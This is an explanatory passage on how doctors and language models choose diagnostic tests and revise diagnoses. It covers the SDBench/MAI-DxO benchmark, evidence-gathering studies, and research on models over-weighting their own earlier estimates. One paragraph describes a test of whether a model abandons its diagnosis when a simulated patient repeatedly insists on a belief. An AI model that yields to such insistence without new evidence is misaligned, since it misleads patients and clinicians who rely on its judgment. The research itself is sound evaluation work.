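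Supporters compare the software with the care that patients get now. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an article in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. The state's AI office cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider and that not taking medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. The death estimate covers every reason for missing medication, so it does not show how many deaths easier renewals would prevent. Fadul argues that if software handles basic acne, dermatologists will have more time for melanoma.

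The office also points out that many renewals already happen with little information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve them from a queue, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. But the office accepts in its May memorandum that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. In long-term illness, the decision to renew often depends on changes that pharmacy records don't show, such as declining kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a recent pregnancy.

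The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a video visit with a clinician. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to agree to one or the other, because a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since their last blood test could therefore refuse both and answer every question honestly, and nothing in their answers would cause the software to hand the case to a person.

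## Which question or test should come next?

The best next question or test is usually the one that should improve the treatment decision most, after allowing for its harm, cost and delay. Software often selects tests by a simpler criterion, such as the largest expected drop in uncertainty or the lowest bill, which can lead to a different choice. In simulations, language models now choose tests well enough to diagnose more cases correctly than general physicians do, but they still fail to request some facts that they identify as important when given them.

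### Information, benefit and cost

Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough. The doctor estimates a 45% chance of virus A, a 45% chance of virus B and a 10% chance of bacterial pneumonia. Both viruses need only rest, while pneumonia needs antibiotics. Antibiotics do 3 units of good to someone with pneumonia and 1 unit of harm to anyone else, so the treatment threshold is a 25% probability of pneumonia.

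The doctor can take a swab that detects virus A, order an X-ray that detects pneumonia, or listen to the chest for crackles, which occur in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients. The figures are invented, and the swab and X-ray are assumed to be perfectly accurate to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Next step | Expected information gain | Expected benefit per 100 patients | Cost per 100 patients |
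|---|---|---|---|
| Swab for virus A | 0.99 bits | 0 units | $2,000 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.47 bits | 30 units | $15,000 |
| Listening to the chest | 0.09 bits | 9 units | No extra cost |

Expected information gain is the average amount by which a result would lower the entropy of the differential diagnosis. To calculate entropy, the software multiplies each diagnosis's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely diagnoses. This patient's differential starts at 1.37 bits. A positive swab, which has a 45% chance, would lower that to zero, and a negative one would lower it to 0.68 bits. The average after the swab, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.38 bits, so the expected gain is 0.99 bits.

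The swab gives twice as much information as the X-ray, but it can't change the treatment. A positive result lowers the probability of pneumonia to zero, and a negative one raises it to 18%, which is still below the threshold. The swab's value of information, the expected benefit to the decision used in the lung-clot example, is therefore zero. Among 100 patients, the X-ray finds all ten who have pneumonia, a benefit of 30 units. Listening to the chest alone finds crackles in 15 patients, six of whom have pneumonia. Treating all 15 does 18 units of good and 9 of harm.

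Each rule leads to a different next step. Information gain gives every distinction equal weight, including the one between two viruses that need the same care. Expected benefit gives no weight to distinctions that don't affect care, but the software needs figures for the benefits and harms of treating each disease. Including cost also requires a judgment about how much money a health benefit is worth. If the doctor listens first and X-rays only the patients with crackles, the X-rays cost $2,250 and find six cases of pneumonia. X-raying everybody finds the other four cases for another $12,750, or about $3,200 per additional case.

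The order of the tests matters too. The swab has no value on its own, but it becomes useful once a patient has crackles, because a positive result would then spare someone with virus A an unnecessary antibiotic. Software that looks only one step ahead can miss such combinations. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation, since there are 6,840 ways to choose and order three tests out of 20, even before counting their possible results.

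All these calculations also depend on the differential diagnosis. If pneumonia is missing from the list, an X-ray to check for it seems to have no value. The early program Pathfinder calculated the value of its next step, but a language model usually reasons in words, so researchers have to judge it by the tests it chooses.

### A benchmark that withholds the results

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which reveals each case in stages, whereas most tests of medical language models supply the whole case at once. It uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic challenges between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and at each turn can ask questions, order tests or give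 a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the full case file, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, rejects vague requests and does not interpret results. If the published case lacks the requested result, the Gatekeeper generates one that fits the rest of the case. An early version replied "not available" instead, from which players could tell that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly problematic and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

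A second language model, the Judge, scores the player's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same. Physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

The benchmark also adds up costs. It counts each round of questions as a $300 visit and takes test prices from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

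### How MAI-DxO chooses

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that can run on different companies' language models. It has one model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses.
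- Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In one version, it also receives the estimated price of an order and can cancel the order.

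These roles cover information and cost, but none of them is responsible for checking whether a result would change the treatment. Also, because the list has only three diagnoses, a dangerous disease in fourth place may never be tested for unless Dr. Challenger brings it up.

In one published run, the panel changed its leading diagnosis after a blood test. The patient was a 63-year-old woman who was breathless and swollen, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. After three rounds of questions, the panel's first choice was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, followed by Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues, and then lymphoma. The panel ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4. The level was normal, so it moved Erdheim–Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third, then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.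 Both results fitted Erdheim–Chester disease.

The sequence sensibly puts the cheap test before the invasive one. But the Gatekeeper, which had access to the diagnosis, made up the IgG4, biopsy and X-ray results. Real results may be less clear, and a normal IgG4 level does not rule out the immune disorder.

In another case, one question replaced several scans. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, running without the panel, identified a toxic reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered tests that included a brain scan, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's list of possible causes included substances the patient could have swallowed in hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

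### From 80% against 20% to 83% against 36%

The 2025 preprint became known for reporting that MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases and physicians in 20%. Its fuller results show what the panel contributed.

| Player | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
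| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The panel's main contribution was to cut the cost by about 70% without losing accuracy. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models Nori and colleagues tested.

The systems worked through all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the newest 56. This difference did not inflate MAI-DxO's score, which was 83.9% on the same 56 cases with no budget limit. The physicians' backgrounds and working conditions matter more to the comparison. Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and doctors in these roles might refer patients like these to a specialist. The researchers also barred them from looking anything up, because they worried that the physicians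 would find the published cases online. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gave the exact figures as 83.2% for the tool and 36.1% for the physicians.

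The physicians' score rose from the preprint's 20% mainly because a fairer test let them consult references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for those without, which is close to the preprint's figure.

The language models had changed as well. MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and in the study's data, much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Yet the headline score hardly moved from the 85.5% that several combined panels running on o3 had reached in 2025. A version designed to save money scored 81%. Reports differ on how much it saved. EconoTimes reports that it cost less than half as much as comparison systems, while IT之家 reports that MAI-DxO cost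 between a third and a half as much as the physicians.

The other big change was a second set of cases, drawn from 325 emergency department records. The preprint had used only difficult teaching cases, so it was unclear whether the results would hold for more common illnesses. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%. ICT&health reports that MAI-DxO also collected more information about patients' backgrounds before choosing tests.

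MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians in the original comparison, 2.3 times when the physicians could use references, and 1.7 times on emergency cases. Its lead shrank as the test became more like ordinary practice, but a gap of 33 percentage points is still large.

### What the simulation leaves out

None of the published cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find disease in people who have none. This also makes it hard to judge whether it orders unnecessary tests. Another scan often helps when every patient has a serious illness. In ordinary practice, a scan that wrongly raises suspicion in 5% of healthy people would send 50 of every 1,000 for further tests, some of them invasive. Avoiding unnecessary tests is especially important for an autonomous agent, such as MIRA from June 2026, because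 a clinician may not check each order.

The benchmark uses price as a stand-in for a test's other drawbacks, but price is a poor measure of harm. The objection to a biopsy for the 90-year-old lawyer with a lung nodule was that it might kill him. Price also leaves out delay, and a cheap test that takes three days is little use to a patient who may die tonight.

The simulated patient is unusually helpful because the Gatekeeper answers from a written record, in clinical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and hide what embarrasses them. A man who has drunk hand sanitiser, for example, may well deny it. The physicians also had to type their questions and could not see or examine anyone.

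SDBench also scores the diagnosis, not the treatment. A doctor may reasonably stop testing once every remaining possibility calls for the same drug, but in the benchmark that doctor would have to guess the diagnosis and might be marked wrong. The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for many of the harder cases.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. EconoTimes reports no start date. The study should show how the system performs with answers from real patients. To show whether the choice of tests helped those patients, the study would need to follow their treatment and recovery.

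### Recognising a useful fact and asking for it

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) examined why models do worse when they have to gather the evidence themselves. The study split each of 320 cases from existing collections into separate facts. The model diagnosed 190 of the cases correctly when it saw all the facts, and the main analysis used 181 of those. Every failure described below therefore happened in a case that the model could solve with full information.

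In the main experiment, the model received the patient's initial complaint and made six requests, each of which could return at most one fact. After each request, a fresh run of the model gave a diagnosis from the facts collected so far. For comparison, the same model received all the facts in the case, but not the correct diagnosis, then chose six as the most useful and ranked them. A fresh run then gave a diagnosis from the top-ranked fact, the top two, and so on.

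After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% when it used the three facts it had picked in hindsight. After six requests, it was right in 42.0%, compared with 75.7% using facts picked in hindsight. The gap narrowed further in the 140 cases that continued to 12 requests, where accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 77.1% using facts picked in hindsight.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The main text attributes them to GPT-5.5, but the detailed methods and results attribute them to DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, with GPT-5.5 only grading the diagnoses. The 40-point gap therefore shouldn't be read as a result for GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison on 59 cases, GPT-5.5 scored 47.5% after three requests and 66.1% with facts picked in hindsight, a gap of about 19 points. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.5 points, which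 could be due to chance.

Of 1,086 requests in the main experiment, 59% returned a new fact, 25% returned one the model already had, and 16% returned nothing. Three requests produced only 2.1 facts on average. But when Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, the shortened list still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. The number of facts therefore explains about a quarter of the gap, and the choice of facts matters more. In 65% of cases, the model's six requests did not return the fact it later ranked first.

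Giving the model a menu of 103 possible questions and tests did not improve its accuracy. On 120 of the cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with or without the menu, partly because the model kept choosing items it had already tried.

One case shows weaknesses in both the model and the experiment. A 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. The model collected facts about swelling and tenderness and settled on an infected joint. In hindsight, the two facts it ranked highest were that the finger had caught in another player's jersey and that the man could not bend its end joint. Together, these point to a torn tendon. The model's sixth request was about injury, but the software that matched requests to facts by their wording found nothing. When the model requested a blood count, the software returned a blood pressure reading. A human patient or nurse would have answered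 better, so the 33.1% probably understates what the model could do in a real conversation.

The hindsight score is also an unrealistic target. Nobody can know before a test whether its result will be informative, and a model that sees all the facts together can work out the diagnosis first and then pick the facts that support it. No doctors did the same task, so the study does not show whether they would have asked better questions.

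Of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (90.8%) also ended with one. In 300 of the 630, the request brought no new fact and the diagnosis always stayed wrong, as one would expect. In the other 330, the request did bring a new fact, but the diagnosis stayed wrong in 272 (82%). Many of those facts were probably of little use. When the new fact was the one the model would later rank first, the diagnosis stayed wrong in 15 of 38 steps. These figures don't show whether models give new evidence the right weight, which would take more controlled tests.

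Ling also found a practical problem with choosing tests by information gain. Across the study, the model's uncertainty could fall while its diagnosis moved further from the correct one. In one case, a 60-year-old man had been breathless for a year because of silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust. The model's first three requests established that he had no fever or cough and that exertion made him worse. These findings changed the model's probabilities a great deal, but lowered the probability of silicosis by 5 percentage points. The three facts the model picked in hindsight, his exposure to dust and two findings on imaging, raised that probability by 85 points.

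The model's probabilities were also unstable. Its leading diagnosis changed in 38% to 53% of comparisons when it received the same evidence again. Software that used such probabilities to calculate a test's expected information gain would partly be measuring noise.

Better questioning seems possible. On 200 other cases with 16 turns each, a more structured method called REFINE was right in 38.0% of them, compared with 23.5% for ordinary free questioning. It also collected more facts, 9.5 on average instead of 5.7.

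These scores are very different from MAI-DxO's 80%, but the two studies also used different rules. MAI-DxO could ask up to five questions or order three tests in a turn, and continue until it was ready to answer. Its Gatekeeper was a language model that could interpret loosely worded requests and invent missing results. The cases and the underlying models also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference in scores comes from MAI-DxO's panel.

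### How good is the first list?

The first tests depend on the first differential diagnosis, and two studies from April 2026 seem to conflict on how well models produce one. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and found their early differentials weak. Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models did better than physicians at three stages of emergency care. In early emergency cases, the model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report that Human Progress reposted.

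Both findings can be true. A model that gets 67% of early diagnoses right is weak by an absolute standard but better than physicians who get just over half right.

The models also differ, since the o1 models reason at length before they answer and a group of 21 will include weaker ones. The tasks differ as well, because naming a patient's disease is easier than listing every disease a doctor should consider. Scoring can widen the gap further. Suppose a patient with chest pain has five plausible diagnoses, and the model lists four of them, including the right one. It passes if the examiner looks only for the right diagnosis, but fails if the examiner requires the whole list. The stricter standard is closer to what choosing a test requires. Only a trial of the same models on both tasks could show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

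Brodeur and colleagues also evaluated o1-preview's choice of the next test directly in an earlier version of the work, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024). Physicians judged the model's choice to be correct in 87.5% of published cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. As Nori and colleagues point out, the model received the presenting information as one prepared summary. It therefore made only one choice per case and could not repeat earlier requests, whereas a quarter of the requests in Ling's main experiment were wasted on repetition.

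## Do doctors and language models revise a diagnosis correctly when new evidence arrives?

Doctors and language models usually change their estimates in the right direction when new evidence arrives, but often by the wrong amount. In one survey, doctors overreacted to some positive test results. In emergency departments, a few words in a triage note seem to make doctors slower to look for another disease. Language models have treated irrelevant details as important, and small models became less accurate when they could see their own earlier estimates.

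### What correct revision requires

By Bayes' rule, the negative CT scan lowered the breathless woman's probability of a lung clot from 25% to 5.6%. A doctor who raised the probability would have revised it in the wrong direction. One who lowered it only to 20% would have underreacted, and one who lowered it to zero would have overreacted.

Each piece of evidence should count only once. Suppose a patient has an even chance of heart failure, and three people in turn write "probable heart failure" in the notes. If each of them had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds would rise from 1 to 8 and the probability to 89%. If the second and third copied the first, the odds should rise only to 2 and the probability to 67%.

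The probability of a diagnosis should not change without new evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a test of this in language models. The model reads a case and ranks five diagnoses, then a simulated patient asserts the same belief about the illness three times, more insistently each time. The test records whether the model's leading diagnosis changes and whether the model adopts the patient's belief. The first assertion may be informative, since people sometimes recognise an illness they have had before, but repeating it adds no evidence.

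Keeping the same diagnosis after new evidence can be correct. If a disease has a probability of 90% and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the probability should fall to 82%, and the working diagnosis should stay the same. A correct revision can also lead to the wrong disease if the evidence is misleading. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore judge a list of diagnoses by what was known at the time. Their scale for revision runs from 1, for no change or a change in the wrong direction, to 5, for a change that fits the strength of the evidence and the starting probability without counting related findings twice. They have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores.

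### What doctors conclude from a test

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate the probability of disease in four invented patients before and after a test. The table gives their median answers, with the values supported by published research in brackets.

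| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2–2.7) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9 (9) |

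The researchers calculated a likelihood ratio from each participant's pair of estimates, so the medians in the last column don't exactly match the ratios you would get from the medians in the other two.

All the probabilities were too high, but for different reasons. With the urine culture, the typical participant revised by the right amount, but the final estimate was at least nine times too high because the starting estimate was too high. With the exercise test, most of the error came from the revision. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises a 10% probability to 22%, not 70%.

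Both errors affected the pneumonia estimate, but the starting probability mattered more. Starting from the participants' 80% and applying the correct likelihood ratio would have given 91%. Starting from 33%, which is within the published range, and applying the participants' exaggerated ratio would have given 70%.

Participants handled most negative results better. Their median likelihood ratios for a negative X-ray, exercise test and urine culture were about right. But their median ratio for a negative mammogram was 1.0, which means no revision, although the result should divide the odds of cancer by at least four.

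Telling doctors how common a disease is would therefore help with the urine culture, but would not correct the overreaction to the exercise test. The survey measured what people say about invented patients, and a doctor who is poor at stating percentages may still make sensible decisions. But the threshold for treatment will often fall between 8% and 80%, so patients with no infection may get antibiotics.

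### Anchoring on a label

Anchoring means giving an earlier judgment more weight than the evidence supports. It is hard to observe with real patients because an earlier judgment is often right and deserves some weight. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) tests for it using the records of 108,019 patients with known heart failure who came to emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs short of breath. A triage nurse noted the reason for each visit before a doctor saw the patient, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

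All these patients had heart failure, so doctors learned little new from a mention of it. Yet after adjustment for other differences, when heart failure was mentioned, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a lung clot and took about 15 minutes longer when they did test. The average testing rate was 13.2%. Doctors were also 6.9 percentage points more likely to order a blood test for heart failure when it was mentioned.

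Emergency department doctors also diagnosed fewer lung clots in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, by 0.15 percentage points against an average of 0.23%. Testing these patients less would have been right if they really had fewer clots, but Ly and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups once they included clots discovered later. About 1.1% of all the patients had a clot by that count. This suggests that the note delayed some diagnoses, though the margin of error leaves room for clots to have been about a fifth rarer in patients with the mention. A nurse may also have written "heart failure" because the patient had swollen ankles or had gained weight, which would be a good reason to suspect heart failure.

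Premature closure goes further than anchoring because the doctor accepts a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient and stops considering others. It was the most common single cause in Graber, Franklin and Gordon's (2005) review of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Reviews of errors can exaggerate the problem because they omit cases in which a doctor stops early and happens to be right.

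Diagnostic momentum occurs when a provisional diagnosis seems more certain as it passes from person to person, although nobody has added evidence. A paramedic's "possible heart failure" can become "heart failure" in the triage note and "known heart failure, worse again" in the admission record. This is the same error as counting three copied notes as three opinions. Software can also start diagnostic momentum if physicians keep trusting a wrong suggestion.

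### The script concordance test

Medical schools have long tested how students revise a diagnosis. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (Hudon, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes the script concordance test, in which a panel of experts sets the marks. A question might describe a breathless patient, propose a lung clot, and then add that one leg is swollen. The student answers on a scale from −2 (a clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

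The experts do not have to agree. Suppose six of ten choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 then earns a full mark, +2 earns half a mark, 0 earns a sixth of a mark, and the negative answers earn nothing.

In a study in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such questions to ten language models and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the main scores. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

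The models were overconfident in that they chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely recognised that a new fact should change nothing. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, 30% of the questions contained a red herring, and the models treated these as significant about 90% of the time, which would be about 27% of all the questions. If the models scored zero on those questions, that would account for most of the marks that even o3 lost.

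McCoy told The Gateway that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were especially bad at this. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already found a hint of it, with GPT-4o beating o1-preview by about five points. Perhaps a model that writes several paragraphs about a finding tends to find some significance in it. But o3, which ranked first, is also a reasoning model, so long reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

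The scores also depend partly on response style. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage warned in 2013 that people can raise their score on this kind of test by avoiding the ends of the scale, so a model that reasons well but often chooses the ends would lose marks. A larger problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, who can share the same error. If the panel overrated a positive exercise test as much as Morgan's participants did, a model that revised by the correct amount would lose marks.

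Most of the models in the study are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 questions among its 30 benchmarks for 61 models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were among the best overall. But that ranking is based on how often a model beats the others across all the benchmarks, so a model could rank first and still be misled by most of the red herrings. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a public comparison of medical AI, lists its script concordance section as "coming soon".

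*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that gathered information step by step, as in an oral examination. Models whose confidence changed more, in either direction, tended to improve more in accuracy, which suggests that they were using the new information. But they often became more certain whether or not their diagnosis was right. This fits Ling's finding that most wrong diagnoses remained after the next request for information.

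### A model that sees its own earlier estimate

Software that follows a patient over time may receive its own earlier assessments along with the new data. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how these earlier assessments affect a language model's estimates. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Half later needed a ventilator with a breathing tube, and the other half, matched for age, sex and type of unit, did not. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. For the patients who did need one, the researchers used only the assessments from before ventilation began.

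The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It made each assessment after the first twice, once from the patient's data alone and once with its previous assessment added. The previous assessment included a probability and the model's reasons, and the model had to either keep or revise that assessment.

| Effect of seeing the previous assessment | Ventilator | Drugs to raise blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
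| Later assessments | 4,580 | 4,444 |
| Estimate became less accurate | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Estimate became more accurate | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| No change | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Average rise in the estimate | 9.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Average rise in error | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |

The second column comes from a separate group of 2,000 patients, half of whom needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. The results in the two columns are close, although both groups came from the same hospital database.

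Seven other models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), showed the same tendency on the ventilator task. In each of the eight models, between 53% and 60% of the estimates whose accuracy changed became worse. Larger models were not reliably better. The share that became worse fell from 60% in the small version of Qwen3 to 57% in the large version, but rose from 56.5% to 57.7% in MedGemma, a model trained for medicine.

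Part of the harm probably comes from the rise in the estimates. Half the assessments were of patients who never needed a ventilator, and some of the rest were made more than 24 hours before the patient needed one, so a model that raised every estimate by ten points for no reason would make more of them worse than better. The Brier score across all the assessments rose only slightly, from 0.281 to 0.284.

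The model also performed barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.545 without the previous assessment and 0.541 with it. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.250 it would have received for giving every patient a probability of 50%. A previous estimate from such a model has almost no value, so any influence it has is likely to do harm. A more accurate model might be harmed less by seeing its own earlier estimates, or even benefit. The eight models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the study does not show how those would behave.

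### Getting worse and getting better

To test how the model responds to evidence, Zeng and Zhang kept its previous assessment fixed and changed only the new readings. In the strongest version, they changed the patient's breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen level by 7 percentage points, and supplemental oxygen by 4 litres a minute.

Qwen3-8B met some criteria for correct revision well. Its estimate rose after worse readings in at least 97% of cases and fell after better readings in at least 87%. It moved further when the readings changed more. The estimate stayed the same 97% of the time when the new data only repeated the old readings, and always when the model was told there were no new readings.

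But the model reacted more to worse readings than to better ones. Strongly worse readings raised the estimate by 45.2 points on average, while strongly better ones lowered it by 25.6. An estimate that starts at 30% can rise further than it can fall, so the researchers also measured each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. On this measure, the imbalance reversed a little for slight changes in the readings but remained for moderate and strong ones. A system with this fault would be slow to lower its estimate as a patient recovers, which could delay a reduction in treatment.

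"Matched" readings are not always equally strong evidence, which weakens this result. The researchers kept the readings within physiological limits, so an oxygen level of 96% can fall by 7 points but rise by only 4, and a patient who needs no extra oxygen can't need less. The imbalance was largest in patients with the lowest previous estimates, who probably had near-normal readings and so little room to improve. The model's weaker response to improved readings may therefore be partly justified.

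### How much should carry over?

In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous probability shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 points. For the drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points. The model's average error was 59 points when the supplied probability pointed the wrong way, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

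Whether the effect should be zero depends on where the earlier figure comes from. Suppose it comes from a doctor who examined the patient and noticed things that nobody recorded. If the new readings favour neither outcome, a doctor's estimate of 10% should stay at 10%, and an estimate of 90% should stay at 90%. The two would then differ by 80 points, so a shift of 26 points would be too small.

In this study, though, the earlier figure gave the model almost no new information. The model already had a summary of the previous 24 hours, which covered the patient's whole stay in intensive care. The researchers had also made up the figure and left the rest of the previous assessment blank, so it came without reasons. Even a genuine earlier estimate would have been based on readings that were mostly still in the summary, so using it too would have counted those readings twice. Nearly all of the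 26-point shift was therefore unjustified.

Software can avoid this by storing the source of each estimate with it. It can then carry over an estimate based on a bedside examination and leave out one that the model calculated from the same record.

### Prompts, filters and arithmetic

Telling a model not to rely on its earlier estimate is the simplest remedy, but it did not work for Qwen3-8B. Zeng and Zhang tried a prompt that told the model to assess the current data before considering the earlier estimate. This reduced the earlier estimate's influence by 1.4 points but did not significantly change accuracy. Another prompt warned that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. It reduced the influence by about as much, but the share of estimates that were worse than those made without the earlier estimate rose by 4 points.

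The researchers then tried filtering the revisions with a simple program. For each new assessment, it checks seven measurements, such as oxygen level and breathing rate, and scores each +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise. If the total is at least 2 in either direction, and the previous assessment moved the estimate in that direction, the software keeps the revised estimate. Otherwise it uses the estimate the model made without seeing its previous assessment.

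This filter kept only 258 revisions, or 5.6% of the later assessments. Of these, 46.9% made the estimate worse, compared with 60.4% of all revisions. A stricter version that required a total of 3 kept 1.7% and was not significantly better.

Even with the filter, the model's estimates were on average no more accurate than those it made without its previous assessment. Withholding the old estimate works better for this model. Instructing the model to look at the data first did not withhold the estimate, because the old figure was still in the input text.

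Software can also revise the probabilities instead of leaving this to the language model. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that asks a patient follow-up questions and calculates the new probabilities with Bayes' rule. This ensures correct arithmetic, but the figures that go into it may still be wrong. If two answers describe the same symptom in different words, the formula counts it twice unless the system corrects for the overlap. *MedClarify* also smooths the result by temperature scaling to keep any one diagnosis from becoming too dominant. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 67%, 18% and 15% would become 50%, 26% and 24%. Smoothing partly offsets double counting, but it also weakens good evidence. If the software started each round from the smoothed figures, even an uninformative answer would make the leading diagnosis look less likely.

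The formula also divides probability only among the diagnoses on the list, and Rao and colleagues found that models' early lists are weak. If the right disease is missing from the list, even a correct calculation will make one of the wrong diagnoses look more likely.

### What doctors can do

A doctor can take the history and examine the patient before she reads the referral or the triage diagnosis, so that an earlier opinion doesn't influence her first assessment. The emergency department study indirectly supports this, since a few words in a note seem to have influenced which tests doctors ordered. But the note may contain something urgent, so one compromise is to read its facts first, such as the drugs, allergies and measurements, and its conclusions later.

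Doctors who form their own opinion first can anchor on it too. In a trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015), British general practitioners diagnosed simulated patients. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were right more often than those who saw no list, but those who saw it only after giving their own diagnosis did not do significantly better. So a second opinion may come too late if the doctor has already settled on an answer. She could instead write down two or three possibilities, without choosing between them, before reading the earlier opinion.

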